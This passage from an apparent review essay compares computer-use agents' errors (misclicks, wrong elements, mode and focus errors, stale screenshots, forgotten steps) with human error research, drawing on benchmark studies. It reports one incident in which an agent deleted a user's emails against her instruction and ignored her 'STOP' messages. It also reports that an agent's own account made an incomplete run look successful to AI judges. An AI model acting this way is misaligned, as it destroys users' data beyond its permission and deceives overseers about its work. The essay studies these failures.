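A computer-use agent's click involves no such process. The model outputs two coordinates, and the surrounding program puts the pointer there. The pointer's starting position doesn't affect this step, and there is no movement to rush. D and MT therefore have no obvious counterpart, and neither does the human trade-off between speed and accuracy.

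An agent's closest equivalent to taking more care is looking at the screen again. In *R-VLM*, Park, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a model predict a target's location, then predict again from an enlarged view of the area around its first prediction. They tested this with SeeClick, a grounding model from 2024, on ScreenSpot, a benchmark that checks whether a model given a screenshot and an instruction clicks inside the target's outline. Accuracy rose from 53.4% to 61.7% without retraining.

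A second look nearly doubled the time per target, from 1.4 seconds for SeeClick to 2.7 for a version that Park and colleagues trained to use the enlarged view. Going from two looks to four doubled the time again and added only 1.1 percentage points of accuracy. So an agent can also trade speed for accuracy, but the developer normally decides how many looks it gets.

### Accuracy and target size

Width is the one term of Fitts's law that clearly matters for agents too. Park and colleagues sorted the targets in another benchmark, GroundUI-1K, by size and found that SeeClick was less accurate on the smaller ones. In *V2P*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect for two newer models on ScreenSpot-Pro, which has 1,581 tasks in professional software on high-resolution screens. Their small targets have the same area as a square 14 to 28 pixels on a side, and their large targets have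 the area of a square at least 42 pixels on a side.

*Seg2Click* (2026) reports results on the same benchmark for a much smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters. It groups targets by the share of the screen they cover: up to 0.01%, between 0.01% and 0.1%, and above 0.1%. On a screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, 0.01% is the area of a square about 29 pixels on each side.

| Model on ScreenSpot-Pro | Small targets | Medium targets | Large targets |
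|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Actor-7B (2025) | 17.5% | 43.1% | 60.3% |
| V2P-7B (2025) | 23.8% | 47.9% | 66.6% |
| Seg2Click, 0.8B (2026) | 9.3% | 46.3% | 70.8% |

The rows use different size classes, so they can't be compared with one another, but accuracy rises steeply with target size in all three. A larger model doesn't necessarily fix this. In Seg2Click's tests, the model with 4 billion parameters hit 21 more medium targets than the one with 2 billion, but six fewer small ones and nine fewer large ones.

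Target size explains only part of the problem. The 0.8-billion-parameter model hit 61.5% of text targets but only 16.4% of icons. Icons are often small, but they also have no words to match against the instruction, so even a model that points accurately may fail to recognise the right one. *PointerBench* (2026), a benchmark for precise clicking, found that models were on average 10.7 points more accurate on the largest quarter of targets than on the smallest, but that size did not fully account for their errors.

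Area can also be a poor measure of how hard a target is to hit. PointerBench includes tasks such as dragging the border between two spreadsheet columns. The border may run down much of the screen but be only a few pixels wide.

Shrinking a screenshot makes targets smaller for the model. If a program reduces a screenshot from 3,840 pixels across to 1,280, a 24-pixel icon becomes 8 pixels wide, and an error of 2 pixels in the model's answer becomes 6 on the real screen. GUI-Actor and V2P process images in patches. Chen and colleagues base their size classes on a patch of 14 by 14 pixels, which is larger than the shrunken icon. Scaling screenshots prevents the coordinate errors that Anthropic warns about, but it makes fine targets harder to see.

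Some models give coordinates on a coarse scale from 0 to 1,000, whatever the size of the screen. On a screen 3,840 pixels wide, neighbouring coordinates are almost 4 pixels apart, which hardly matters for a button but could matter for a column border.

None of these studies gave a model the same screens at several resolutions, which would have isolated the effect of shrinking. The closest evidence is the gain from zooming in, which was greatest where Park and colleagues expected small, crowded icons. Zooming in raised SeeClick's accuracy from 30.0% to 47.1% on desktop icons, but only from 78.0% to 79.1% on text in mobile apps.

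### Rewarding a near miss

Developers can train grounding models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The simplest score is 1 for a click inside the target and 0 for anything else. A click one pixel outside the target then scores the same as one on the other side of the screen, so if every attempt misses, the model can't learn which was closest.

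Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, replaced this score with a bell curve centred on the target. They took the idea from records of people using Android phones, whose taps clustered around the middle of each control and thinned out towards its edges. The reward for a click that is dx pixels off horizontally and dy pixels off vertically is

R = exp(−½[(dx/σx)² + (dy/σy)²])

where σx and σy are half the target's width and height. For a button 40 pixels wide, a click in the centre earns 1, a click on the left or right edge earns 0.61, and a click one pixel beyond the edge earns 0.58. At 60 pixels from the centre, the reward is down to 0.01. A second reward compares the area that the model predicts with the target's real area, because a click anywhere inside a button works.

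Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, while the much larger UI-TARS-72B scored 38.1%. The models differ in more than the reward, so this doesn't show how much the bell curve contributed. Chen and colleagues tested a related idea more directly. They trained V2P to concentrate its attention in a bell curve around the target's centre, and when they removed that part of the training, its accuracy fell from 52.5% to 47.5%.

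Both papers link the bell curve to Fitts's law, but strictly speaking, the law doesn't describe where clicks land within a target. The curve is part of the calculation of effective width. GUI-G² also uses it to train agents, rather than presenting it as a finding about how they miss. The reward is almost zero several button widths from the target, so it probably helps most when clicks are already close.

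### The chance of hitting a button

If an agent's clicks did scatter in a bell curve around the centre of the intended button, we could calculate how often it would hit. Suppose the horizontal and vertical errors are independent and both have standard deviation σ. The click is inside a button of width W and height H if the horizontal error is less than W/2 and the vertical error is less than H/2. The chance of the first is erf(W/(2√2σ)), as in the model of human errors, and the chance of the second has the same form. Multiplying them gives

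P(hit) = erf(W/(2√2σ)) × erf(H/(2√2σ))

If σ were 6 pixels, a value chosen for illustration, the agent would hit a 16-pixel square about 67% of the time, a 24-pixel square 91% of the time and a 44-pixel square 99.95% of the time.

The formula also shows why a target's area is a poor guide to how often the agent will hit it. A column border 4 pixels wide and 400 pixels tall has the same area as a 40-pixel square. The agent would hit the square 99.8% of the time and the border 26% of the time, because the extra height cannot make up for the missing width.

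The account so far covers only near misses, which land a short distance from the intended control. An agent can also make a wrong-element click, which lands on a different control, at any distance from the intended one. A click that strays onto an adjacent button is both. But if a model has picked out "Save As" instead of "Save", it may click the exact centre of "Save As", and a smaller σ would only make it hit the wrong button more reliably.

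To include these errors, let q be the chance that the model locates the wrong element altogether:

P(hit) = (1 − q) × erf(W/(2√2σ)) × erf(H/(2√2σ))

The next table uses σ = 6 pixels and, again for illustration, q = 5%.

| Button | Scatter only | Scatter and wrong elements |
|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 px | 67% | 64% |
| 24 × 24 px | 91% | 87% |
| 44 × 44 px | 99.95% | 95% |

At 44 pixels, almost all the remaining failures are clicks on the wrong element, so enlarging the button further would achieve almost nothing. Human touch accuracy showed no comparable ceiling in the experiments above, where success passed 99% on targets less than a centimetre across.

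### Where the misses land

The two-part formula is a hypothesis, and testing it requires a record of where agents' misses land. *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing one. It covers 161,640 predicted clicks from ten open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five sets of grounding tasks. It classifies each miss by whether it fell on another element or on the background, and by whether it was near the target or far from it. A miss counted as near if it fell inside a rectangle centred on the target and three times its width and height.

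Between 74% and 88% of the misses, depending on the set of tasks, hit another element. The researchers calculated that if the models had clicked at random, only about 23% to 39% of the misses would have hit another element. Far clicks on another element were the largest of the four classes for every model on every set.

A "far" miss can still be close to the target in pixels. For a 20-pixel icon, the rectangle ends 30 pixels from the centre, so an icon two places along in a toolbar would be outside it. Misses were also denser near the target. Every combination of model, task set and rectangle size that the researchers tried had at least 2.7 times as many misses per unit of area inside the rectangle as outside.

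Misses can be densest near the target even when most of them land far away, because the rectangle is such a small part of the screen. Around a 50-pixel button on a 1,920-by-1,080-pixel screen, the rectangle covers about 1% of the area. If 20% of the misses fell inside it, they would be about 23 times as dense there as outside.

This pattern is difficult to explain by scatter alone. A single bell curve with σ = 16 pixels gives a hit rate of 24% for a 21-pixel square and 66% for a 42-pixel square, close to V2P-7B's 23.8% on small targets and 66.6% on large ones. But 42 pixels is the lower limit of the large class, and the same curve gives a hit rate of 98% for an 80-pixel button. It therefore fits the results only if most of the large targets were just over 42 pixels.

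It also predicts the wrong distances. With that curve, about one miss in eight would fall outside the rectangle for a 21-pixel target, and almost none would for a 42-pixel one. *ConClick* included V2P-7B among its models and ScreenSpot-Pro among its task sets. It sorted misses into four classes, and the largest was far clicks on another element, which must therefore have made up at least a quarter of the misses.

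The models also tended to make the same wrong choices. When at least two models missed a target, at least two had picked the same wrong element in 55% to 79% of cases. Independent random errors would rarely coincide this often, unless most of them landed on the same neighbouring control. Something about these elements leads the models to choose them. The next section, on description slips, discusses why agents confuse one object with another.

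Still, we can't tell from these results which element each model had picked as its target. In a grounding benchmark, the instruction specifies the target, but a click on the wrong element could mean that the model misunderstood the instruction or found the right element and gave the wrong coordinates. *MedSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of clinical software, attributes its "far misses" to a failure to match the instruction with the right element, after setting aside two other known causes.

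An example from *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) shows that this inference isn't always safe. A model told to click "Notifications" correctly described the entry as lying between "Privacy and data" and "Security and logins", then gave coordinates that didn't match its description. Without that description, an investigator could have mistaken the click for a wrong choice of target. In another example from the study, the model clicked the wrong part of the right element.

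Some apparent misses are not errors. For instance, a web shop may link both a product's picture and its name to the same page, and a benchmark that outlines only the name will count a click on the picture as a miss. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked what clicks did instead of where they landed. Their program carries out a click in a browser, blocks any request that would change data on the server, and compares the outcome with that of clicking the intended target.

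About a fifth of three strong models' rejected clicks on a code-hosting site had the intended effect, as did about a third in an online shop. The screenshots in ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version of ScreenSpot, can't be clicked, so human reviewers assessed the rejected clicks and judged 6.4% to be equivalent to correct ones. The wrong-element figures in *ConClick* are probably somewhat too high for the same reason, though not by enough to change the overall conclusion. *ConClick* reports that an AI model reviewed 500 of the wrong-element clicks and confirmed 94% as errors.

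A model that hits its target more often can also click the wrong element more often. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Libra-8B was more accurate than UI-TARS-1.5-7B (54.8% against 49.7%), but it also clicked the wrong element more often (38.2% of all attempts against 33.0%). UI-TARS more often clicked the background, where a click may have no effect. A user who asked an agent to review an invoice might prefer that it click empty space rather than "Pay now".

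The researchers then tried to train a model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to stop choosing the wrong element. They used 4,292 examples that paired the right element with a wrong one that other models had chosen, along with the same number of ordinary examples. The model's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 54.7% to 66.0%, but wrong-element clicks fell only from 33.8% to 30.3% of all attempts. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from attempts that had previously hit no element.

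Wrong-element clicks may also depend on size. When the researchers also let the trained model compare its first answer with answers from enlarged parts of the screenshot, wrong-element clicks fell further, to 25.9%. One explanation is that similar controls were easier for the model to tell apart when enlarged. If so, q in the formula would be higher for tiny icons than for big buttons, and enlarging a control would help the agent recognise it as well as hit it.

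No published study seems to have measured, for each target size, how many pixels agents' misses land from their targets. *ConClick* divided each distance by the target's dimensions, pooled all the sizes and did not fit a bell curve, so its data support a second kind of error but don't give a value for σ or q. An experimenter could estimate both by showing an agent the same page with its buttons at several sizes, and recording the target it named and the exact position of each click. One interface experiment has tried larger buttons with agents. The discussion of the size and spacing of destructive buttons covers that experiment and the odds of hitting a neighbouring button.

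## Wrong object, wrong mode, or a screen that has changed

Clicking more accurately doesn't help an agent that has chosen the wrong target. An accurate click can also fail because the program is in a different state from the one the agent assumes, or because the screen has changed since the last screenshot.

### Descriptions that fit more than one object

Norman's description errors, also called description slips, happen when a person's description of the intended object is loose enough to fit something else. One person in his collection meant to measure out rice but poured cooking oil into the measuring cup, because both were in glass containers on the counter. Another meant to press the tab key, a large bar at the top of the keyboard, but pressed the space bar, which was also large but at the bottom.

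Objects on a screen often look more alike than containers in a kitchen, because software produces them from a template. A list of customers might have 20 rows, each with an identical "Edit" link. "Click Edit" fits all of them, so an agent that chose at random would be right 5% of the time. Adding that the link is blue wouldn't help, because they all are. "Click Edit in the row for Dana Reyes" fits only one link, unless two customers have that name. Two open windows of the same spreadsheet program cause the same difficulty.

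An investigator can test an agent's description of a link by showing it, with the screenshot, to someone who doesn't know the task. If that person can't tell which link to click, the description was too vague. If they find the link at once, the description was clear enough and the model failed to use it.

The models in *ConClick* often clicked the same wrong element. The instruction may have fit two controls, one of them more prominent, or the models may have learned the same wrong meaning for an icon. Counting shared errors doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

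### Wrong files, rows and slides

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted errors of this kind in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, while building GUI-RobustEval, a test of whether agents can recover from a bad step. They collected failed runs from 12 agents. Experts found the action that caused each failure and gave it one or more of 11 labels. The researchers then replayed the runs up to the error or a few steps beyond it, and had agents try to finish the task from there.

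| Error type | Definition | Times assigned | Average success after takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong file, cell range, column, slide or other data | 40 | 12.7% |
| Incorrect UI element | Used the wrong control although the right one was available | 64 | 43.1% |
| Grounding failure | Specified the right action but carried it out inaccurately | 105 | 35.2% |

Of the 518 labels the experts assigned, about 8% were "wrong target" and about 12% were "incorrect UI element". One error could receive several labels, so these percentages are not shares of failed runs.

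Agents recovered from wrong targets far less often than from wrong controls. One likely reason is that using a wrong control tends to have a visible effect, such as opening an unexpected menu, while a correct edit in the wrong row looks like a success. Similarly, one of Norman's informants poured orange juice into her coffee mug, drank it, and noticed only when she wanted coffee and saw the remains of the juice. The difference may also exist because the tasks in which agents chose wrong files or slides were harder.

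Wrong objects caused a similar share of failures in longer tasks. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted 619 failed runs by cause. The agent worked on the wrong records, objects or time range in 8.1% of them, and chose a control with the wrong function in 7.3%. Grounding failures caused 6.0%.

One of their tasks required the wage figure from a user's most recent prior-year tax return. The agent reached a page listing returns for 2024 and 2023, and opened the one for 2023. Another task called for five events in HooliCalendar, a web application. The agent created them in the desktop's own Calendar program, so none of them reached the shared calendar and nobody received an invitation.

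Some of these errors are mistakes rather than description slips. An agent that meant to open the latest return but picked the wrong entry made a slip, while one that believed 2023 was the latest year made a mistake. The categories include both, so their counts are an upper limit on the number of description slips of these kinds.

Bu and colleagues included a partial safeguard in the prompt they used to train their own agents. The agent must identify each target explicitly, by name where possible, or by shape, colour and position if it has no name. This should help with unlabelled icons. But every link in the customer list is named "Edit", so an agent could follow the rule and still write an ambiguous description. A stricter rule would require the agent to include whatever distinguishes the target from other elements with the same name.

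### How people make mode errors

A mode error happens when someone misjudges the state a system is in. Most of the mode errors in Norman's collection involved computers. Some people typed the symbol that marked the end of a text in one editor into systems that didn't require it. Others tried to delete a file with the editor's command for deleting a line.

University of Alberta lecture slides illustrate the problem with vi, a text editor with a command mode and an insert mode. Pressing l moves the cursor in command mode but types an l in insert mode. The user presses i to start inserting and Escape to stop, so the effect of a key depends on an earlier keystroke that the user may have forgotten.

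Norman turned his analysis into advice for designers in a 1983 paper, *Design rules based on analyses of human error*. O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* summarises the advice as better system configuration for description errors and better feedback for mode errors. The system should show its state clearly, ideally in an unambiguous form that also makes the user's options easy to see.

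Feedback can mislead if it shows something other than the state that matters. The Alberta slides give the example of a relief valve that was stuck open at Three Mile Island. Its indicator light was off, which meant that the power to the valve was off, but the operators misread this as meaning the valve had closed.

Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) compared two kinds of feedback in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*. Participants used a text editor with separate modes for inserting text and for giving commands. The researchers counted a mode error whenever someone tried to navigate in insert mode or to insert text in command mode. Some participants changed mode from the keyboard and others with a foot pedal, in each case with or without the current mode shown on the screen.

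The pedal and the visual signal both reduced mode errors, but the pedal reduced them more. It gave kinesthetic feedback, meaning that people could feel which mode they were in from their own position and movement. The pedal may have worked better because people could feel it while reading the text, whereas they had to look at the visual signal to notice it.

### What an agent can find out about the mode

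An agent has to work out the mode from the screenshot, any text the surrounding program supplies, and the record of its own actions, because it can't feel a pedal under its foot as a person can. Screenshots are often poor evidence, as *Tactile* pointed out about controls that are selected or focused.

Keyboard focus determines which field or window receives the next keystroke. A focused text box often shows a blinking cursor, but a screenshot may be taken while the cursor is invisible. Many keyboards have a Caps Lock light, which a screenshot doesn't show. A drawing program may mark the active tool only with a slightly darker icon. If an agent selects several files and then scrolls, pressing Delete may remove files that are no longer in view.

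The agent's record of its own actions can also be wrong. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents' speed, includes 100 tests of the software that passes a model's actions to the computer. In one test, the software silently dropped a request to press Caps Lock, so the text that followed arrived in lowercase. An agent in that position would have good reason to think Caps Lock was on. The developers found the fault by comparing the requested input with the keyboard events the machine received, and then corrected it.

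Input methods, which turn keystrokes into characters for languages such as Chinese, add another mode. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of office work across several applications, agents typed through simulated keystrokes. The Chinese input method often intercepted these and treated them as Pinyin, the spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, which corrupted the text and triggered unintended shortcuts. A person would normally see suggested characters after the first few letters, but an agent that sends a whole sentence at once sees only the result.

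Developers can supply the missing signal as text. At each decision, the agent in *A11yLTLNav* (2026), a system for detecting problems with keyboard and screen-reader navigation, receives a line stating whether an editable field has focus. Its instructions are to move to an editable field before typing if none has focus, and to read the focused element's description before pressing Enter or Space.

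This closely follows Norman's rule about feedback. The line also has an advantage over a light in the corner of a screen, because it is part of the input the model uses to choose its action. The model can still fail to act on it. A stricter design would have the surrounding program reject typing while no field has focus.

### Typing into a text box that has no focus

Unlike a click, which includes its own coordinates, a keystroke goes to whichever element has focus. An agent can therefore choose the right text and the right box and still type into something else.

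In an example that Hu and colleagues recorded, an agent running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to draft a post of two or three paragraphs on LockedIn, a simulated professional network. It correctly opened the window for writing a post and issued the command to type, but the text area did not have focus. The text went into Firefox's quick-find bar, which searches the current page, and the post remained empty. The agent observed this and typed the text again, still without giving the text area focus.

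Hu and colleagues class this as a grounding failure, a category in which they include misplaced focus. It also fits the definition of a mode error, because typing would have been right if the text area had been focused. The typing step had no coordinates to correct. The agent needed to click inside the text area first.

Repeating an action can make sense after a near miss, because a model's clicks vary and a second click may land on the button. But a mode stays the same until something changes it, so repeating the same keystrokes is likely to fail in the same way. To recover, the agent had to infer from the empty post and the text in the search bar that the keyboard focus was not in the post. This is a single run by one model, so we can't tell from it how often agents repeat such errors.

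In an example from Bu and colleagues' training data, an agent clicked the terminal icon twice and then typed several commands. The terminal was open but the file manager was in front of it, so the commands went into the file manager's search box, which found no results. The agent recognised the problem and closed the file manager to get back to the terminal. That error was harmless, but text meant for a search box could do damage if it ran as a command in a terminal.

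In the same data, an agent had to set the hue of a picture to 5.5 and typed the number into the correct field, which then read "55155.9". The agent had not selected the field's existing contents, so typing did not replace them. It then pressed Ctrl+A to select them all and typed the value again.

Some focus errors produce no warning because the action succeeds, but in the wrong window. In one *WindowsWorld* case, an agent was supposed to copy data from Excel into Word. It failed to switch applications and pasted the data back into the Excel sheet. *WindowsWorld* attributes the error to the model not confirming which window was active before using the clipboard.

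An agent can also misjudge what a program is doing. In another case from Hu and colleagues, an agent tried to type a command, but it never reached the terminal. Although the terminal showed an empty prompt, the agent described the command as still running and chose to wait 96 times in a row, until it ran out of steps. Waiting would have been sensible if the command had been running.

Neither team counted mode errors separately. Hu and colleagues put misplaced focus under grounding failures and misread program states under a different heading, which accounts for 8.0% of their failed runs. None of Bu and colleagues' 11 types is specific to modes. We know that agents make mode errors, but not what share of agents' failures these errors cause.

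### Keyboard shortcuts

Developers often encourage agents to use the keyboard. The prompt in *Towards Scalable Lightweight GUI Agents via Multi-role Orchestration* (2026) tells the agent to try shortcuts first in any situation and to use the Tab and arrow keys to reach very small controls. Hu and colleagues' prompts for some agents also favour shortcuts, because these keep working when the layout changes.

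An agent that follows this advice should miss fewer buttons, but it will depend more on the focus being where it expects. Ctrl+S saves whichever document is active, and Ctrl+V pastes into whichever window is in front. Whether the advice helps overall depends on how often an agent misclicks and how often it misjudges the focus, and the second rate is unknown.

The multi-role prompt reduces the risk by instructing the agent to click a box before typing in it. If the box already contains text, the agent should click it, press Ctrl+A to select the text and press Backspace to delete it. But if the click lands on the document behind the box, the same keys may erase the whole document. Taking a screenshot between the click and the deletion could let the agent notice the mistake, although it would add a step.

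### Acting on a screenshot that is seconds old

An agent can judge the object and the mode correctly and still act too late. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the delay between observation and action for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks, which included managing files, running terminal commands and using a browser. The delay was measured from when the program captured the screenshot to when it sent the click or keystroke to the computer.

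The average gap was 6.51 seconds, ranging from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. This is only a rough estimate of the delay, because ten tasks are a small sample and Anthropic has since released newer models. Most of the delay is hard to avoid, since the model has to process the screenshot and choose an action before the program can carry it out.

In those seconds, a page's buttons may shift down as it finishes loading, or a new email may move every message in the inbox down one row. The agent then clicks where its target used to be. Some targets disappear, such as the short-lived messages that offer to undo an action (see the section on undo).

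A small risk at each step can add up over a task. Suppose, for illustration, that changes which could spoil a click occur at random moments, on average once every five minutes, or 300 seconds. The chance of at least one during a gap of Δ seconds is

P(change) = 1 − e^(−Δ/300)

The chance of such a change during a 6.51-second gap is about 2%. Over 50 steps, the gaps total almost five and a half minutes, and the chance of at least one such change during them is about 66%.

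Sending several actions at once makes the problem worse, since the later ones rely on an even older screenshot. Hu and colleagues therefore warn some agents, in their prompts, against grouping actions when an action depends on seeing the result of the previous one.

### When the layout moves under a person's finger

People have this problem too when a web page shifts just as they are about to tap a link. But a person usually watches the target while reaching for it, and can adjust unless it moves in the last fraction of a second. The average gap Xu measured is about 65 times as long as the perceptual delay of Klar and colleagues' simulated mouse user.

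People's vision also has gaps. The Alberta slides describe saccadic masking, in which visual perception is blocked while the eyes move. Someone may therefore not notice that a window scrolled during an eye movement. These gaps are much shorter than an agent's, but there seem to be no published measurements of how often people and agents miss their targets when the same layout shifts, so we can't say how much more often agents would miss.

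Someone who taps the wrong link has often seen the page move, so they know why the tap failed. An agent that works from screenshots has one image from before the click and one from after. If the second shows an unexpected page, the agent may not know whether its click was inaccurate or the layout changed between the first screenshot and the click.

### Checking the screen again before the click

Xu proposes that the program around the model check the screen again right before each action. The program compares the area around the target with the same area in the screenshot the model used. It also compares the two screens as a whole and the lists of open windows. If it finds a relevant change, it blocks the action, and the agent can look at the new screen and decide again.

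The check adds less than 0.1 seconds, because the program compares images and lists without calling the model. If the remaining gap were 0.1 seconds, the gaps in the 50-step example would add up to 5 seconds. The chance of a harmful change during at least one gap would fall from about 66% to under 2%.

Comparing images can't detect a change that isn't visible. The code behind a button may change while the button looks the same, or the focus may move between two fields whose appearance doesn't show which one has it. The check is therefore least useful for the hidden modes that agents already find hard to detect. It also doesn't help with description slips, because the wrong row looks the same as it did when the agent chose it.

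A strict comparison of the whole screen could also block clicks because of harmless changes. If a video were playing in one corner, it would stop every click. Comparing only the area around the target works better in such cases, and checking the list of windows can reveal a new window that the agent needs to consider.

### Whether a click on a changed screen is a slip

In such a click, the model chose the right target and gave the right coordinates for the screenshot it had. The click is still a misclick, and judged by its result it looks like a slip, because the agent meant to press one control and pressed another.

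When the screen changes after an agent has chosen where to click, it makes more sense to treat the misclick as a timing failure of the whole system, alongside the misclicks that occur when a program fails to rescale coordinates. The closest human category is a mode error, because the click would have been right in an earlier state of the screen. But Norman's mode errors begin when someone misjudges the current situation, whereas the agent judged the situation correctly before it changed.

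The agent shares the blame if it had a warning, such as a screenshot that showed the page still loading. A careful user would have waited for the layout to settle. An agent that clicked at once made a mistake, because its plan did not allow for a change it could have expected.

The four questions for classifying wrong clicks can miss timing failures. If an investigator marks the coordinates on the screenshot the model saw, the click will appear to have hit its target. To find the real cause, the investigator needs an image of the screen at the moment of the click. A program that checks the screen again could save one. Without that image, a developer might mistake the failure for a pointing error and train the model to avoid correct coordinates.

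## Forgotten steps and intruding habits

An agent with an up-to-date screenshot can still leave out a step, or do what is usual instead of what the user asked. People make both errors. Norman attributed them to schemas that lose activation or are overridden by stronger ones.

### Why people drop the last step

A post-completion error occurs when someone achieves their main goal but omits a final step that follows it. Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, give the example of leaving a bank card in the machine after withdrawing cash. In software, someone might finish a letter and close the program without saving.

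Byrne and Bovair studied the error with a computer game in which participants fired a phaser at enemy ships. Participants had to switch on a component called the Tracker before firing and switch it off after destroying the ship. The researchers measured each participant's working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Some participants also had to recall letters while they played.

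*The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) reports that people with high memory capacity and no letters to recall forgot the Tracker about 15% of the time, while people with low capacity who also had letters to recall forgot it about 75% of the time. Byrne and Bovair proposed that a heavy memory load tends to push out the remaining step once people have achieved the main goal.

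Li and colleagues then tested the effect of interruptions. Their 31 participants made doughnuts on a simulated machine by filling in five compartments in a fixed order, and had to clean the machine after each batch. During some batches, an arithmetic task took over the screen for 75 seconds. The researchers calculated how often people forgot to clean the machine, how often they went to the wrong compartment, and how often they forgot to activate the right one before using it.

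| Time of interruption | Forgot to clean | Wrong compartment | Forgot to activate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately before the step | 29.8% | 22.6% | 3.2% |
| Earlier in the task | 8.9% | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| No interruption | 8.6% | 0.6% | 4.0% |

Li and colleagues explain the first two columns with a model in which a goal's activation fades over time and each completed step prompts the next. An interruption just before cleaning breaks the link between the previous step and cleaning. After an earlier interruption, people still have steps to complete that lead up to cleaning. The machine was also already signalling for the next order, which gave people another goal to pursue.

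Forgetting to activate a compartment is like typing into a window without selecting it first, a focus error that agents also make. Interruptions had no significant effect on forgetting this step, so this error may have a different cause from the other two errors.

Experienced professionals also forget steps. US investigators found that crew error was a cause of 27 major airline accidents between 1987 and 2001. Dismukes reports in *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory* that an accidentally omitted step of normal procedure played a pivotal role in five of them.

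### What counts as forgetting in an agent

An instruction in a model's input at step 1 is still there word for word at step 40 if the surrounding program keeps sending it, and a pause of 75 seconds makes no difference. But programs drop old screenshots, and many summarise the history when it becomes too long for the model, so an agent can lose information all at once. It can also fail to use information it still has.

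In OSReward, Sun and colleagues define memory errors as failures to retain, recall or update information from earlier in a run, so that the agent contradicts its own history or repeats finished work. Searching the same empty folder twice would be an example. Finishing a letter but stopping without saving it would probably fall under reasoning and planning, their largest group of errors, because that is where they put premature stopping. Choi and colleagues similarly class premature stopping as a cognitive failure. Counts of memory errors are therefore a poor measure of how often agents forget to save.

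An agent may skip Save because it has lost track of the step or because it assumes that the program saves automatically. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with two participants who never cleaned the machine after a batch. They excluded both because they might never have learned the procedure correctly.

A developer could apply the same test by running a task 20 times. If the agent never saves, the omission probably comes from missing knowledge, which makes it a mistake. If the agent skips saving in only three runs, it can evidently do the step, and the omission looks more like a lapse. The test isn't conclusive, because a model's judgment can also vary between runs.

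A missing step is hard to spot afterwards, because there is no wrong click to find. Sun and colleagues had 27 AI models judge whether agents had completed their tasks, and in two-thirds of the wrong verdicts, the models accepted an incomplete task. One task required the command "git status", which lists the changes in a code project. The command never appeared in the terminal, but the agent's own account made the run look successful.

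Omissions may be even harder to find in long runs. On OSWorld tasks, the accuracy of eight judges fell from 76% to 57% when runs exceeded 16 steps, and the share of failed runs they wrongly passed rose from 20% to 37%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the judges seeing only the last five screenshots, which aren't enough to confirm that an agent completed every part of a long task.

The delay also affects recovery. In Bu and colleagues' recovery tests, Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of tasks when it took over immediately after an error, but 33.5% when it took over five steps later. These figures cover all error types in GUI-RobustEval, so they don't give a rate for missed steps. Errors in planning and in judging progress, which are probably the closest to missed steps, were much harder to recover from than errors in carrying out an action.

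### An instruction lost from a long history

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted on the blog of Willison, a software developer. The agent started deleting her emails anyway.

In the log, Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" two minutes later, but the agent continued. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that she had to run to the computer to stop it. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI-written summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the number of deleted emails in the hundreds.

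Yue attributed this to compaction, in which the program replaces a long history with a shorter summary to fit the model's input. The same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, and she concluded that the summary had left out her instruction. In Reason's terms, the agent had taken in the instruction and then lost it from storage.

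This diagnosis is plausible but not certain. Before the incident, Yue had deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as unsure whether she had missed any. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after her new messages, unless those messages didn't reach the model while it was running commands.

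OpenClaw was issuing commands rather than clicking buttons, so this was not strictly a computer-use error. But an agent that clicks through a mail program can lose an instruction the same way if its history is summarised.

The risk grows with the length of the task. Suppose, for illustration, that each compaction preserves a given instruction with probability s, independently of the others. An instruction that one summary omits will be missing from later ones too, so the chance that it survives n compactions is

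P(kept) = sⁿ

If an instruction has a 95% chance of surviving each compaction, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten. A short trial can't reveal this risk if the history never gets long enough to need compaction, which Yue thought was the case with her test inbox.

### Habits and learned preferences

A capture slip, such as Norman's drive home without the fish, requires a well-practiced routine. That routine continues unless the person is paying attention at the point where the intended actions differ from it.

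Training gives agents tendencies that could have a similar effect. A model trained on many examples of someone writing an email and clicking Send will tend to assign Send a high probability whenever a finished email is on the screen. If a user asks it to save the email as a draft, the instruction has to outweigh that tendency. In the notation for an agent's step, the error becomes likely when π gives the usual action a high probability even though the goal g calls for a different one.

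Unlike an agent, a person becomes automatic at a task by repeating it. An agent uses the same model for its thousandth click on Send as for its first, so repetition doesn't change its behavior unless a developer trains the model further or the program supplies records of earlier runs. Distraction also makes a person more likely to follow a habit, an effect with no obvious equivalent in agents.

In two experiments, Tamborello (2009), in *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, found that people adapt their routines to changed circumstances quite readily, and that what they do next depends on more than how often actions occur together. The results favoured a theory in which people organise routines under goals. A computer-use agent's tendency to take a common next action is therefore at most part of what psychologists mean by habit.

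### Whether expertise makes errors more likely

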